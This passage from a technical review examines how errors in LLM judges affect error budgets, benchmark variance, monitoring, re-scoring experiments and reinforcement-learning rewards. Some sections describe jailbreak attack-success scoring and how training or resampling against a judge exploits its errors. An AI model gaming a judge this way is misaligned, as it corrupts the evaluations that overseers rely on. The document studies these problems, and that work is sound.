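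The guarantee is an average over all the certification sets that the developer might have drawn. Sets on which the cascade fails certification count as zero error, and they offset sets on which a bad cascade passes by luck. For example, a single stage with a 5% limit, 318 certification questions and a true risk contribution of 6% would pass about one time in seven. Its error averaged over all certification sets is below 1%, so the guarantee holds, but users face an error of 6% whenever the stage passes. The release gate of Feng and colleagues instead limits the chance of approving a system that exceeds its tolerance, which is often more useful.

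Fallback answers also count as zero error. In the three-stage example, 5% of inputs go to the fallback because no stage accepts them. If 40% of the fallback answers were wrong, users would get wrong answers to 6.2% of all inputs, although the certified quantity would still be 4.2%. A cascade that failed certification every time would satisfy any budget, however bad its replacement was. Sun and colleagues leave joint control of accepted and fallback answers to future work. In the meantime, a team can give the fallback its own line in the budget and measure its error separately.

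### Results with a 45% budget

Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of Llama-3.2-3B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-14B on MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. They report their main results at a budget of 45%, which would allow the cascade to accept wrong answers to almost half of all questions. At that budget, CompCRC passed on all three tests, and so did Global-CRC, an alternative that certifies only the total. The theorem doesn't cover a budget chosen after seeing which budgets pass.

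| | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong accepted answers, CompCRC | 16.7% | 23.7% | 35.0% |
| Wrong accepted answers, Global-CRC | 18.0% | 25.3% | 37.0% |
| Final accuracy, CompCRC | 83.3% | 75.3% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy of GLM-4-9B alone | 85.0% | 86.7% | 69.3% |
| Smallest budget at which CompCRC passed | 35% | 30% | 40% |

The advantage over Global-CRC is four to six questions out of 300 on each test. A developer with these models would have done better using GLM-4-9B alone, which was cheaper and more accurate than the certified cascade on all three tests. The experiment shows that the procedure can be carried out, but not that it can certify a budget as tight as most applications would need.

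Giving cheap stages larger error limits, rather than giving all stages equal limits, increased accuracy per unit of cost by 11% to 47% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.0 points.

Local limits show which stage is responsible for a failure, but they also cause failures that a single overall limit would not. On GSM8K with a 25% budget, the three certification figures added up to 18.2%, but the cascade failed because Qwen3-14B had 11 wrong acceptances in 384 questions and its limit was 10. The other two models had unused budget, but the rules don't let one stage use another's.

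The MMLU results also raise doubts about whether the certification and test questions came from the same mix. At the 45% budget, the certification figures added up to 40.6%, but the same cascade wrongly answered only 16.7% of the test questions. With about 300 questions or more in each set, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the certification questions were probably harder. This mismatch made the cascade look worse than it was on the test set, but easier certification questions could let a cascade pass when it should fail.

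### Total Evaluation Error: a budget of variance

An error budget for an average score can divide up the variance of that average, which is the square of its standard error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls this approach Total Evaluation Error. A benchmark's average might change with different test items, a different judge, prompt wording or temperature (a setting that controls randomness), or a second run. A small pilot study varies these factors together to estimate how much variance each one adds and how they interact, such as when one judge is unusually strict about certain items.

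A projection formula then predicts the variance of the average under any other design. For N items, V prompts, M judges and R repeated runs, leaving out the temperature terms, it is

σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(item × prompt)/(NV) + σ²(item × judge)/(NM) + σ²(prompt × judge)/(VM) + σ²(residual)/(NVM) + σ²(repeat)/(NVMR)

Adding items does not reduce the judge term, which falls only when the evaluator averages over more judges. Repeated runs reduce only the last term. If the components are independent, their variances add, so their standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of squares.

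Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three judges and 141 responses from four models:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The three judge-related terms make up 73% of the variance, and between 68% and 83% when any one judge is left out. If additional judges varied as much as these three, doubling the number of judges would reduce the standard error by about 20%. Doubling the number of items would reduce it by about 10%, and no number of items would reduce it by more than a quarter.

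Most of the possible improvement takes relatively few extra calls. Compared with one judge and one prompt, using three judges and three prompts cut the projected standard error by 49% and needed nine times as many calls. Adding two more prompts and running everything eight times raised the number of calls to 120 times the original and reduced the error by only another 5%. With the original number of calls, using fewer items and more judges would have reduced the error by 9%.

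Intervals that ignore the choice of judge and prompt become less reliable as data accumulates. On Chatbot Arena, Messing computed 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt at a time. The target was the average over three judges and five prompts, not the human verdict. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the target only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the average for that judge and prompt.

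This choice of target reflects the method's main limit. Total Evaluation Error measures how consistent the scores are, not whether the judges are right. Messing says that checking whether they are right requires outside labels. If all the judges accept the same bad output, they add no judge variance, so the 51 questions that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong would contribute little to such a budget. Averaging can still improve accuracy by removing the quirks of individual judges. In the Arena data, it raised agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% for scores on a five-point scale, and from 68.3% to 69.6% for direct choices between two responses.

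The shares also depend on which choices the pilot study varies. In a test on MMLU that used an answer key instead of a judge, prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Including one faulty prompt, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, would have raised that share to 70%.

### Allocating judge calls

Some judges give a different score each time they see the same answer, and the scores vary more for some answers than for others. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, studied how to divide a fixed number of calls, B, among K answers to minimize the largest error in any answer's average score. Their rule gives each answer i a share of the calls proportional to its score variance, σᵢ². Every average then has about the same standard error, √(Σσᵢ²/B).

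For example, suppose three answers have variances of 0.1, 0.4 and 2.5, and the evaluator can afford 30 calls:

| Variance | Calls, equal split | Standard error | Calls, proportional split | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.32 |

The proportional split makes two of the averages less precise to improve the worst one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error is at most √[(2Σσᵢ²/B) × ln(2K/δ)], if large deviations are no more common than in a normal distribution. An evaluator doesn't know the variances beforehand, so the practical version, ROBIN-HOOD, first calls the judge equally often on every answer. It then divides a cautious upper estimate of each answer's variance by the number of calls already made on that answer, and makes each further call on the answer with the largest ratio.

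Saha and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a collection of rated responses, and 30 stored ratings per answer from each of two small judges. When GPT-4.1 nano rated helpfulness, ROBIN-HOOD's largest error after 50,000 calls was 0.27 points. An equal split gave 0.41 with the same number of calls and 0.29 with 100,000. They conclude that the method roughly halves the number of calls needed. In four of their eight comparisons, it did at least as well as an equal split with twice as many calls, and in the other four its error was 6% to 22% higher. The benefit also depends on a setting that they tuned, and a poor choice removed most of it.

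The theory assumes that the judge's errors average out to zero, so extra calls reduce random error but not bias. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) extends the approach to several judges with different prices and gives more weight to judges whose scores vary less. This is sensible if all the judges are unbiased. If they aren't, the judge whose scores vary least still gets the most weight, even if its scores are consistently wrong.

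### Tracking whether a budget is spent

Certification shows whether a system met its error budget when the developer tested it, but a budget that covers a whole quarter needs continuous tracking. Randomised human audits can estimate the error rate as outputs arrive, though ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable when a team checks them repeatedly.

The confidence sequences that Ameur and colleagues use avoid this problem. In a simplified version, suppose the budget allows 5% wrong results and people check randomly chosen outputs one by one. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the true error rate is above 5%. Each wrong result multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.855, and each correct one multiplies it by 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.955, where 0.9 sets the size of the bets.

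If the error rate is 5% or less, these bets don't favour the gambler, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore look at the total after every check and raise an alarm if it reaches 20 units, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. After 60 checks, the gambler would have 0.46 units if 3 results were wrong and 48 units if 10 were wrong, well above the alarm level.

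The full method makes such bets against every possible pass rate, in both directions and with several bet sizes. The confidence sequence consists of the rates against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units. Each bet uses the audit estimate described earlier, so unchecked outputs also contribute. The team can change the audit rate in response to earlier results, as long as it sets each audit probability in advance and keeps it above a fixed minimum.

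Multiplying the sequence's bounds on the error rate by the number of outputs so far gives a range for how much of the error budget has been used. If a team expects 100,000 outputs in a quarter and tolerates a 5% error rate, its budget is 5,000 wrong results. If the sequence's bounds are 4% and 9% after 40,000 outputs, the system has used roughly 1,600 to 3,600 of the 5,000.

Monitoring several systems also requires a budget for false conclusions. To keep the total risk at 5% across ten systems, Ameur and colleagues would allow each system's sequence a risk of 0.5%, which raises the threshold from 20 units to 200.

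### What voids a budget

Dependence can make a budget's total too small even when every entry is correct. Dependence between the stages of a cascade doesn't cause this problem when their contributions add exactly, but a source of error shared by all the entries still can, such as the people who label the certification data. If they overlook a fifth of the wrong answers, every stage's measured contribution is a fifth below its true value. A measured total of 4.2% would then mean a true total of 5.25%, above the 5% budget.

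Drift in the inputs can push the total error over budget even if no stage's error rate changes. In the three-stage example, suppose the inputs get harder, so that stage 1 accepts 50% of them instead of 60% and stage 3 accepts 20% instead of 10%. If the error rates among accepted answers stay the same, the stages contribute 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0 points, for a total of 5.5. Sun and colleagues leave to future work both changes in the mix of inputs and questions that depend on earlier ones.

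Monitoring can detect drift, but the guarantee for a confidence sequence assumes a constant true error rate. It holds for one unchanged agent on independently drawn tasks, but not across updates to the agent or for clusters of related tasks. The simple alarm allows the rate to vary below 5%, but it reacts slowly after a long period with few errors. After 1,000 checks with 30 wrong results, the gambler has almost no money left, so if the error rate then rose to 15%, the alarm would need about 540 more checks to go off, compared with about 56 if the team had just restarted it. Teams should therefore restart monitoring after every update and at regular intervals, and divide the permitted risk of false alarms among the restarts.

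Optimising against the judge changes the error rates, and even simple resampling can do this. If stage 1 could draw up to four answers and return the first one it accepted, its contribution could rise from 1.2 to as much as 4.8 points, almost the whole budget. The winner's curse also inflates leaderboard scores when a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result. Messing estimated that choosing the best of 27 equally good versions would add 56 points on Chatbot Arena's rating scale if a single judge and prompt replaced the human voters. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced the gain to 32 points.

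Scholz argues against worst-case addition because the worst combination of parts hardly ever occurs unless someone chooses it deliberately. Training a model against a judge comes close to doing that, because the outputs that the judge overrates earn the most reward. Worst-case addition is then the safer rule, but it needs limits that hold for every output. A factory can establish such limits by inspecting every part, but a judge's error rate on a sample of outputs is only an average, which doesn't limit the error on any one output.

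## Re-scoring experiments: how often judge error changes a conclusion

Re-scoring experiments measure the damage that judge error does in particular cases, whereas the theory so far describes the damage it could do. Researchers take outputs that already have reference labels and have a judge score them. They then make the same decision twice, once from the labels and once from the scores, and count how often the two results differ. They count decisions rather than verdicts because a judge can get hundreds of verdicts wrong without changing which of two systems ranks first, while a single wrong verdict can change which answer a user receives.

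### Choosing the best of four responses

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models of similar quality, and each response had a stored quality score from 0 to 1 that served as the reference label. GPT-5 scored each response on its own, on a scale from 0 to 100. Landesberg then compared GPT-5's top-rated response with the response that had the highest reference score and with a random choice.

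Choosing responses by GPT-5's scores recovered only 21% of the possible gain over random choice, even though the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels, which many teams would consider good enough. For example, if random choices averaged 0.70 in quality and perfect choices 0.80, GPT-5's choices would average 0.721. GPT-5 picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice.

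The overall correlation is misleading because it reflects both how well the judge recognizes which prompts tend to get good responses and how well it tells apart responses to the same prompt. A judge that gave 90 to every answer to an easy question and 40 to every answer to a hard one would correlate well with the labels, but it would have to choose at random among answers to the same question. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from the scores and labels, the correlation fell to 0.27.

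The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompts and the correlation within them:

r = √(B₁B₂) × r(between) + √(W₁W₂) × r(within)

B₁ and B₂ are the shares of variance that lie between prompts, 74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the labels. W₁ and W₂ are the remaining 26% and 19%. The weights are therefore 0.77 and 0.22. Differences between prompts contribute 0.41 of the 0.47, and differences within them contribute 0.06. A judge that could not distinguish the four responses would still have reached 0.41, and one that tracked their differences perfectly would have reached only 0.63.

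Easy comparisons inflate the figure further. Adding a deliberately bad fifth response to each prompt raised the correlation to 0.82 and the recovered gain to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at ranking the other four. Across five judges, recalibrating the scores without changing their order improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the recovered gain almost unchanged.

The choice of judge mattered a great deal on a sample of 500 of the prompts:

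| Judge | Overall correlation | Within prompts | Possible gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The reference labels come from an earlier evaluation pipeline, and Landesberg calls them proxies for true quality. GPT-5.2's lead may therefore partly reflect the labeling method.

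### Ties and direct comparisons

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while the labels were tied in only 16%. When responses tie for the top score, the choice between them has to be random. When GPT-5's scores did differ, the better response scored higher 67.6% of the time, but counting each tie as half right lowers this to about 55%.

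In many of these ties, GPT-5 had a preference that its scores did not show. When Landesberg showed it both responses together for 7,000 pairs and asked which was better, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the recovered gain rose from 21% to 61%. Among the 3,662 pairs with tied scores but different labels, GPT-5 now chose one response in almost every case and was right 78.5% of the time. The 61% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad response.

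The evidence that direct comparisons help is less clear when choosing among four responses. In an exploratory test with incomplete comparisons, they raised the recovered gain from 21% to 51%. But in a stricter test that compared every pair and accounted for the extra computing, they did worse than scoring each response separately, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

### Statistical conclusions from judged texts

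Social scientists use language models to label texts, such as whether a sentence from a party manifesto is economically right-wing. They then test whether the label is more common in one group of texts than in another. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often these tests give a different result than the same tests run on human labels. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks from published research, and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human-label result in statistical significance or direction.

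| Source of labels | False effects | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The rate of false effects is a share of the hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant effect. The rates of missed and reversed effects are shares of the hypotheses for which human labels showed a significant effect. The overall risk gives the two groups' error rates equal weight, regardless of how many of the 2,361 hypotheses fall in each group. Missed effects were the most common error for every model, though for the best models false effects were nearly as common. Even when GPT-4o found a real effect in the right direction, its estimate of the effect's size was within 10% of the human-label estimate in only 2.7%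 of cases.

The formulas for comparing two systems also apply to two groups of texts, and they show how judge error can hide a real effect or create a false one. Suppose a researcher has 250 sentences from each of two parties, and 30% of one party's sentences and 20% of the other's are right-wing. Human labels would typically give a p-value of about 0.01. The judge in the running example shrinks the gap from 10 points to 7, which raises the p-value to about 0.11, so the researcher misses the effect. Now suppose 25% of each party's sentences are right-wing, but the judge's false acceptance rate is 0.20 for one party and 0.35 for the other. The judge would label 37.5% of the first party's sentences and 48.75% of the second's as right-wing, a false effect with a p-value of about 0.01. Collecting more sentences would let the researcher detect the real effect, but it would also make the false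 one look more convincing.

Highly accurate labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. In one essay classification task, some labels had an F1 score (a common accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. For several models and tasks, the models' errors did more damage than the same level of random error would have, which suggests that the errors were systematic.

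Errors were most common near the usual significance threshold of 0.05. When the human labels gave a p-value just above it, model labels produced a false effect in close to 70% of cases. The human results are also estimates, and a second group of annotators might have reversed some of these borderline conclusions too, so not all of the 31% is due to model error. But false and missed effects remained common far from the threshold, where doubtful human results are a weaker explanation. The models are also now old.

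A small number of human labels prevented false effects better than a large number of model labels. With 100 human labels and no model, the rate of false effects was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers added uncorrected model labels. But a sample that small misses many real effects, and even with 1,000 human labels the overall risk was about 20%. Statistical corrections similar to PPI reduced the rate of false effects to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

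Researchers can also exploit judge error by choosing a model and prompt that give the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses without an effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. For 68% of the real effects, at least one combination reversed the direction. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tests a remedy in which researchers commit to an analysis before the model that will label the data exists. Of seven configurations that gave a wrong result with an earlier model, six did not with the first eligible model released afterwards. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the result suggests that many of these errors are specific to one model.

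### Attack success rates in safety tests

Safety researchers test whether adversarial prompts can make a model comply with harmful requests. They report an attack success rate, usually the share of requests for which a judge flags at least one response as harmful. A false positive here is a harmless response that the judge flags.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of scoring eight attack methods, using 50 requests and three small open models. The first scoring method counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, the second uses a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third uses Qwen3-30B to grade how specific and convincing the response is.

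| | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight methods | 68% | 20% | 27% |
| Method A | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Method B | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Method C | 62% | 7% | 53% |

Method A ranks first under the first two scoring methods and last under the third. In 31 of the 50 final responses from one model, it only restated the request, without refusing or answering it. The classifier was much more lenient than Qwen3-30B on method A and much stricter on methods B and C, so no single adjustment for strictness would reconcile their scores. The scoring methods also differed in how they chose among several responses to one request, which accounts for some of the gap. The experiment shows that the conclusion depends on the judge, but it can't show which judge is right because it had no reference labels.

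*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human ratings of 6,642 responses from four models, all of which an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The raters found only 1,437 harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps this percentage with its complement). On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other safety judges performed close to chance.

The comparison with a coin flip applies only to this sample. Every response in it had already been flagged by one judge, rightly or wrongly, so it left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The same judges would be more accurate on a model's full output. But attack success rates are calculated from flagged responses, so the 22% affects them directly.

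False positives also changed how the methods ranked. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful. That method generates many responses per request and counts the request as a success if the judge flags any of them, so it has the same problem as resampling until the judge accepts. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of flagging each harmless response, a request with 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of counting as a success.

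However, this correction can be too large. If a request has five flagged responses and each independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, there is a 71% chance that at least one is harmful, but multiplying by 0.22 would count the request as only 22% of a success. The paper sensibly recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

The false positives in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could reorder the attack methods because they favoured some methods over others. Random errors would have done less harm. In the *XL-SafetyBench* simulations described earlier, the ranking of models stayed stable even when the assumed error rates doubled for five of the countries.

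### When several answers are acceptable

Re-scoring also depends on the reference labels, and some questions have more than one reasonable answer. A rater may think a comment is toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another, but most labelling tasks require a single choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how this requirement affects which judge looks best.

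Suppose that 40 of 100 raters consider a comment clearly toxic, 30 consider it clearly harmless, and 30 find both answers reasonable. If the last 30 split evenly when forced to choose, 55 raters say "toxic" and the comment is labeled toxic. If they all choose "harmless", only 40 say "toxic" and the label flips, although nobody's opinion has changed. A judge that shares the raters' opinions could therefore appear to disagree with them only because it resolves doubtful cases differently. Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced choices alone cannot reveal how many raters would have accepted each answer, unless the instructions specify what to do when both answers seem reasonable.

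One study tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 tasks, such as rating toxicity and the fluency of summaries. The judges differed widely in how they resolved doubt, both when asked to choose one answer and when asked to mark every reasonable answer. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with human raters who had to choose one answer, and Mistral Small came seventh. Mistral Small was best when the judges were compared with all the answers raters would have accepted, and Claude's decisions to allow or block a comment were 30% less consistent with the raters'. On fluency, choosing a judge by one common agreement measure increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points.

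The human ratings in this comparison are partly simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed that some share of the raters who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, and varied that share. With the best forced-choice measure, the loss from picking the wrong judge stayed small until the share reached 20% to 30%. The experiment therefore shows that the way people collect labels can change which judge ranks first, but not how often this happens in practice. Fixing the problem takes few extra ratings, since collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as having them for every item. Adding a clearly defined "maybe" option also solves it.

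### The case that noise averages out

In *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, Mishler argues that an inaccurate judge can still help a developer choose between two agents. The analysis appears on the website of TensorZero, which makes software for developing AI agents. Mishler accepts that a noisy judge can't be trusted on a single output. But the developer needs only each agent's average score, and the random error in an average shrinks as the number of outputs grows.

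Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the judge adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.25. A developer then needs about 220 outputs from each of two agents with a true gap of 0.05 to put them in the right order 95% of the time. With a perfect judge, the developer would need 87. Halving the gap would quadruple both numbers.

Mishler tested the argument on five tasks with programmed measures of success. Each task had 25 versions of an agent and 50 runs per version, which gave 300 pairs of versions to rank per task.

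| Task | Correlation for single runs | Correlation for averages | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.81 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Wordle | 0.41 | 0.96 | 87% |
| Data extraction, named entities | 0.08 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Data extraction, confidentiality agreements | 0.28 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Business management | 0.22 | 0.50 | 64% |

On Wordle, a judge that was poor at grading single games ranked the agents well. On the last two tasks, the judge put more than a third of the pairs of agents in the wrong order. The results probably favour the judges somewhat, because a language model designed each judge using training examples that included the true measure. The judged and true averages also came from the same 50 runs, so a lucky set of runs would raise both.

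The argument fails under the reversal condition given earlier, when the judge's errors favour the worse agent by more than the true gap. If the judge in the example favoured the worse agent by 0.06, it would give the right order 37% of the time with 220 outputs from each agent and only 1% of the time with 10,000. Mishler states this condition and describes a common way it can arise, when a judge gives extra credit for polish and one agent's outputs are more polished. The argument also requires that the outputs resemble those the agent will produce in use and are not too strongly related to one another.

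### Where averaging worked and where it failed

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested these conditions with current judges. Five models judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems, and each comparison already had one human vote. Agreement on single comparisons was low for all five. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, had a median of 0.22. For 23 pairs of systems, the human votes clearly favoured one side. The judges' conclusions on those pairs were:

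| Judge | Same as humans | Opposite | No clear winner | Rank correlation, all nine systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | 7 | 9 | 0.17 |

The results for the first two judges strongly support Mishler's argument. Their kappas were only 0.30 and 0.27, yet 25 verdicts were enough to reproduce the human preference reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs. Doing the same with human votes took 50 or more on eight of the pairs, because individual voters are noisy too.

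The argument fails for GPT-6 Luna, which did not reliably reproduce the human preference on 16 of the 23 pairs with any number of verdicts tested, up to 100. Opus failed on eight pairs and Sonnet on six. More verdicts might have been enough for some of these pairs, but where a judge favours the wrong system on average, more verdicts only make the wrong result more certain. Luna favoured Anthropic's systems much more than human voters did, and averaging can't remove this kind of unequal error. However, the reference is Arena voters' preferences, so the low scores for Opus and Sonnet may reflect different tastes instead of worse judgment.

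A developer without human labels can't easily tell which kind of judge they have. Han and Kim checked whether a second judge from another company would help. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree removed no errors, since their one wrong conclusion was the same. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of its errors but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs, and one of those was still wrong.

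The other experiments violate Mishler's conditions in different ways. In Landesberg's test, every prompt is a separate decision among four responses, so errors on one prompt can't offset errors on another. Baumann and colleagues compared averages, but when a judge errs more on one group's texts, it creates a difference between groups that a larger sample can't remove. In the safety tests, the judges produced more false positives for some attack methods than for others. The four-agent benchmark described earlier had the same problem.

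### What fixed outputs cannot show

Re-scoring usually uses outputs that existed before the judge saw them, so the measured error rates apply to systems that were not rewarded for scoring well with that judge. A judge error that is rare on stored outputs can become common once a model trains on the judge's scores, and re-scoring the stored outputs does not reveal this. Landesberg explicitly leaves such repeated optimisation out of scope.

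*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives limited evidence of what happens when outputs respond to a judge, because one of its attack methods used a judge's scores to guide its search. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the safety judge JailJudge had an AUC of 0.64 for the ordinary version of that method and 0.48, slightly worse than chance, for the guided version. People did not consistently rate responses from later in the search as more harmful. The search changed only the prompts, not the model.

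## Training experiments: judge error used as a reward

Most experiments on judge error in reinforcement learning start with a checker that is correct, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. The researchers introduce errors into its verdicts during training but keep the correct verdicts to track the model's true accuracy.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

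1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight.
2. The judge gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

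If the judge accepts four answers out of eight, those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

When errors are random, a good answer earns an average reward of s and a bad one earns f. Subtracting the group's average removes whatever reward the two have in common, which leaves a learning signal proportional to s − f, or J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for a model that learns to answer a single question. In the simplest case, the true pass rate θ changes at a speed proportional to

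J × [θ(1 − θ)]² / √[p(1 − p)]

where p is the judged pass rate. The sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is above zero, θ rises towards 1.
- If J is zero, θ drifts at random.
- If J is below zero, θ falls towards 0.

In this model, random errors with a positive J slow training down but don't change where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a judge with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect one, but this is only a rough guide because the slowdown also depends on p. According to their equation, training with the judge in the running example runs at 70% of the speed it would with a perfect judge when θ is 0.50, 47% when θ is 0.10, and 23% when θ is 0.99.

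Many developers also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that θ then settles where this penalty balances the reward signal, so a judge with a smaller J leaves the model at a lower final accuracy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. With such a penalty, longer training can't recover the accuracy lost to random errors.

### Flipping rewards at random

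Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 training steps and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

| J | Bad answers accepted (f) | Good answers rejected (1 − s) | Accuracy after training |
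|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The judge in the second row has the same error rates as the running example, and training with it produced 73% of the gain from perfect verdicts. The last row shows how suddenly the result changes below zero. However, the runs were too short to show whether the noisy judges would eventually have matched the perfect one, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

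The two judges with J = 0.3 gave different results, and false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues link this to their predictions for the last stage of training, but those predictions favour the judge that never rejects a good answer, and that judge did worse. The equation above explains this better. At a pass rate of 0.13, the judge that did worse, which accepts 70% of bad answers, spreads rewards so widely that its signal is less than half as strong as the other judge's. On questions the model usually gets right, the equation predicts that false rejections do more harm.

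In a second experiment, one model tolerated more reward error and another tolerated less. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained models on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an older method than GRPO. They flipped rewards by question, so every wrong answer to a flipped question earned 1 and every right answer earned 0. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

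Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when rewards were flipped for 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning, since it also learned less from correct rewards.

Qwen's tolerance of reward errors may be largely particular to Qwen. In another test, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded about 40 phrases associated with reasoning, such as "First, I need to". Qwen still reached a peak of 70.2%, before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result from Shao and colleagues, who raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama models gained little or got worse.

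Memorisation is one possible reason. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If a model has already memorised the answers, almost any reward may be enough to make it produce them. This matters for the whole literature because, of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

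### Why flips to single answers do more harm

Lv and colleagues flipped rewards for whole questions because they expected flips to single answers to have little effect beyond slowing training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two kinds of flip and found the opposite. They trained two models with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three software tests, and flipped 10% of the test results in four patterns. The table gives each model's best score on 90 other problems. The score is roughly the average percentage of tests its programs passed.

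| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All results for a question | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test, for every answer to a question | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All tests for one answer | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| One test for one answer | 85.4 | 87.5 |

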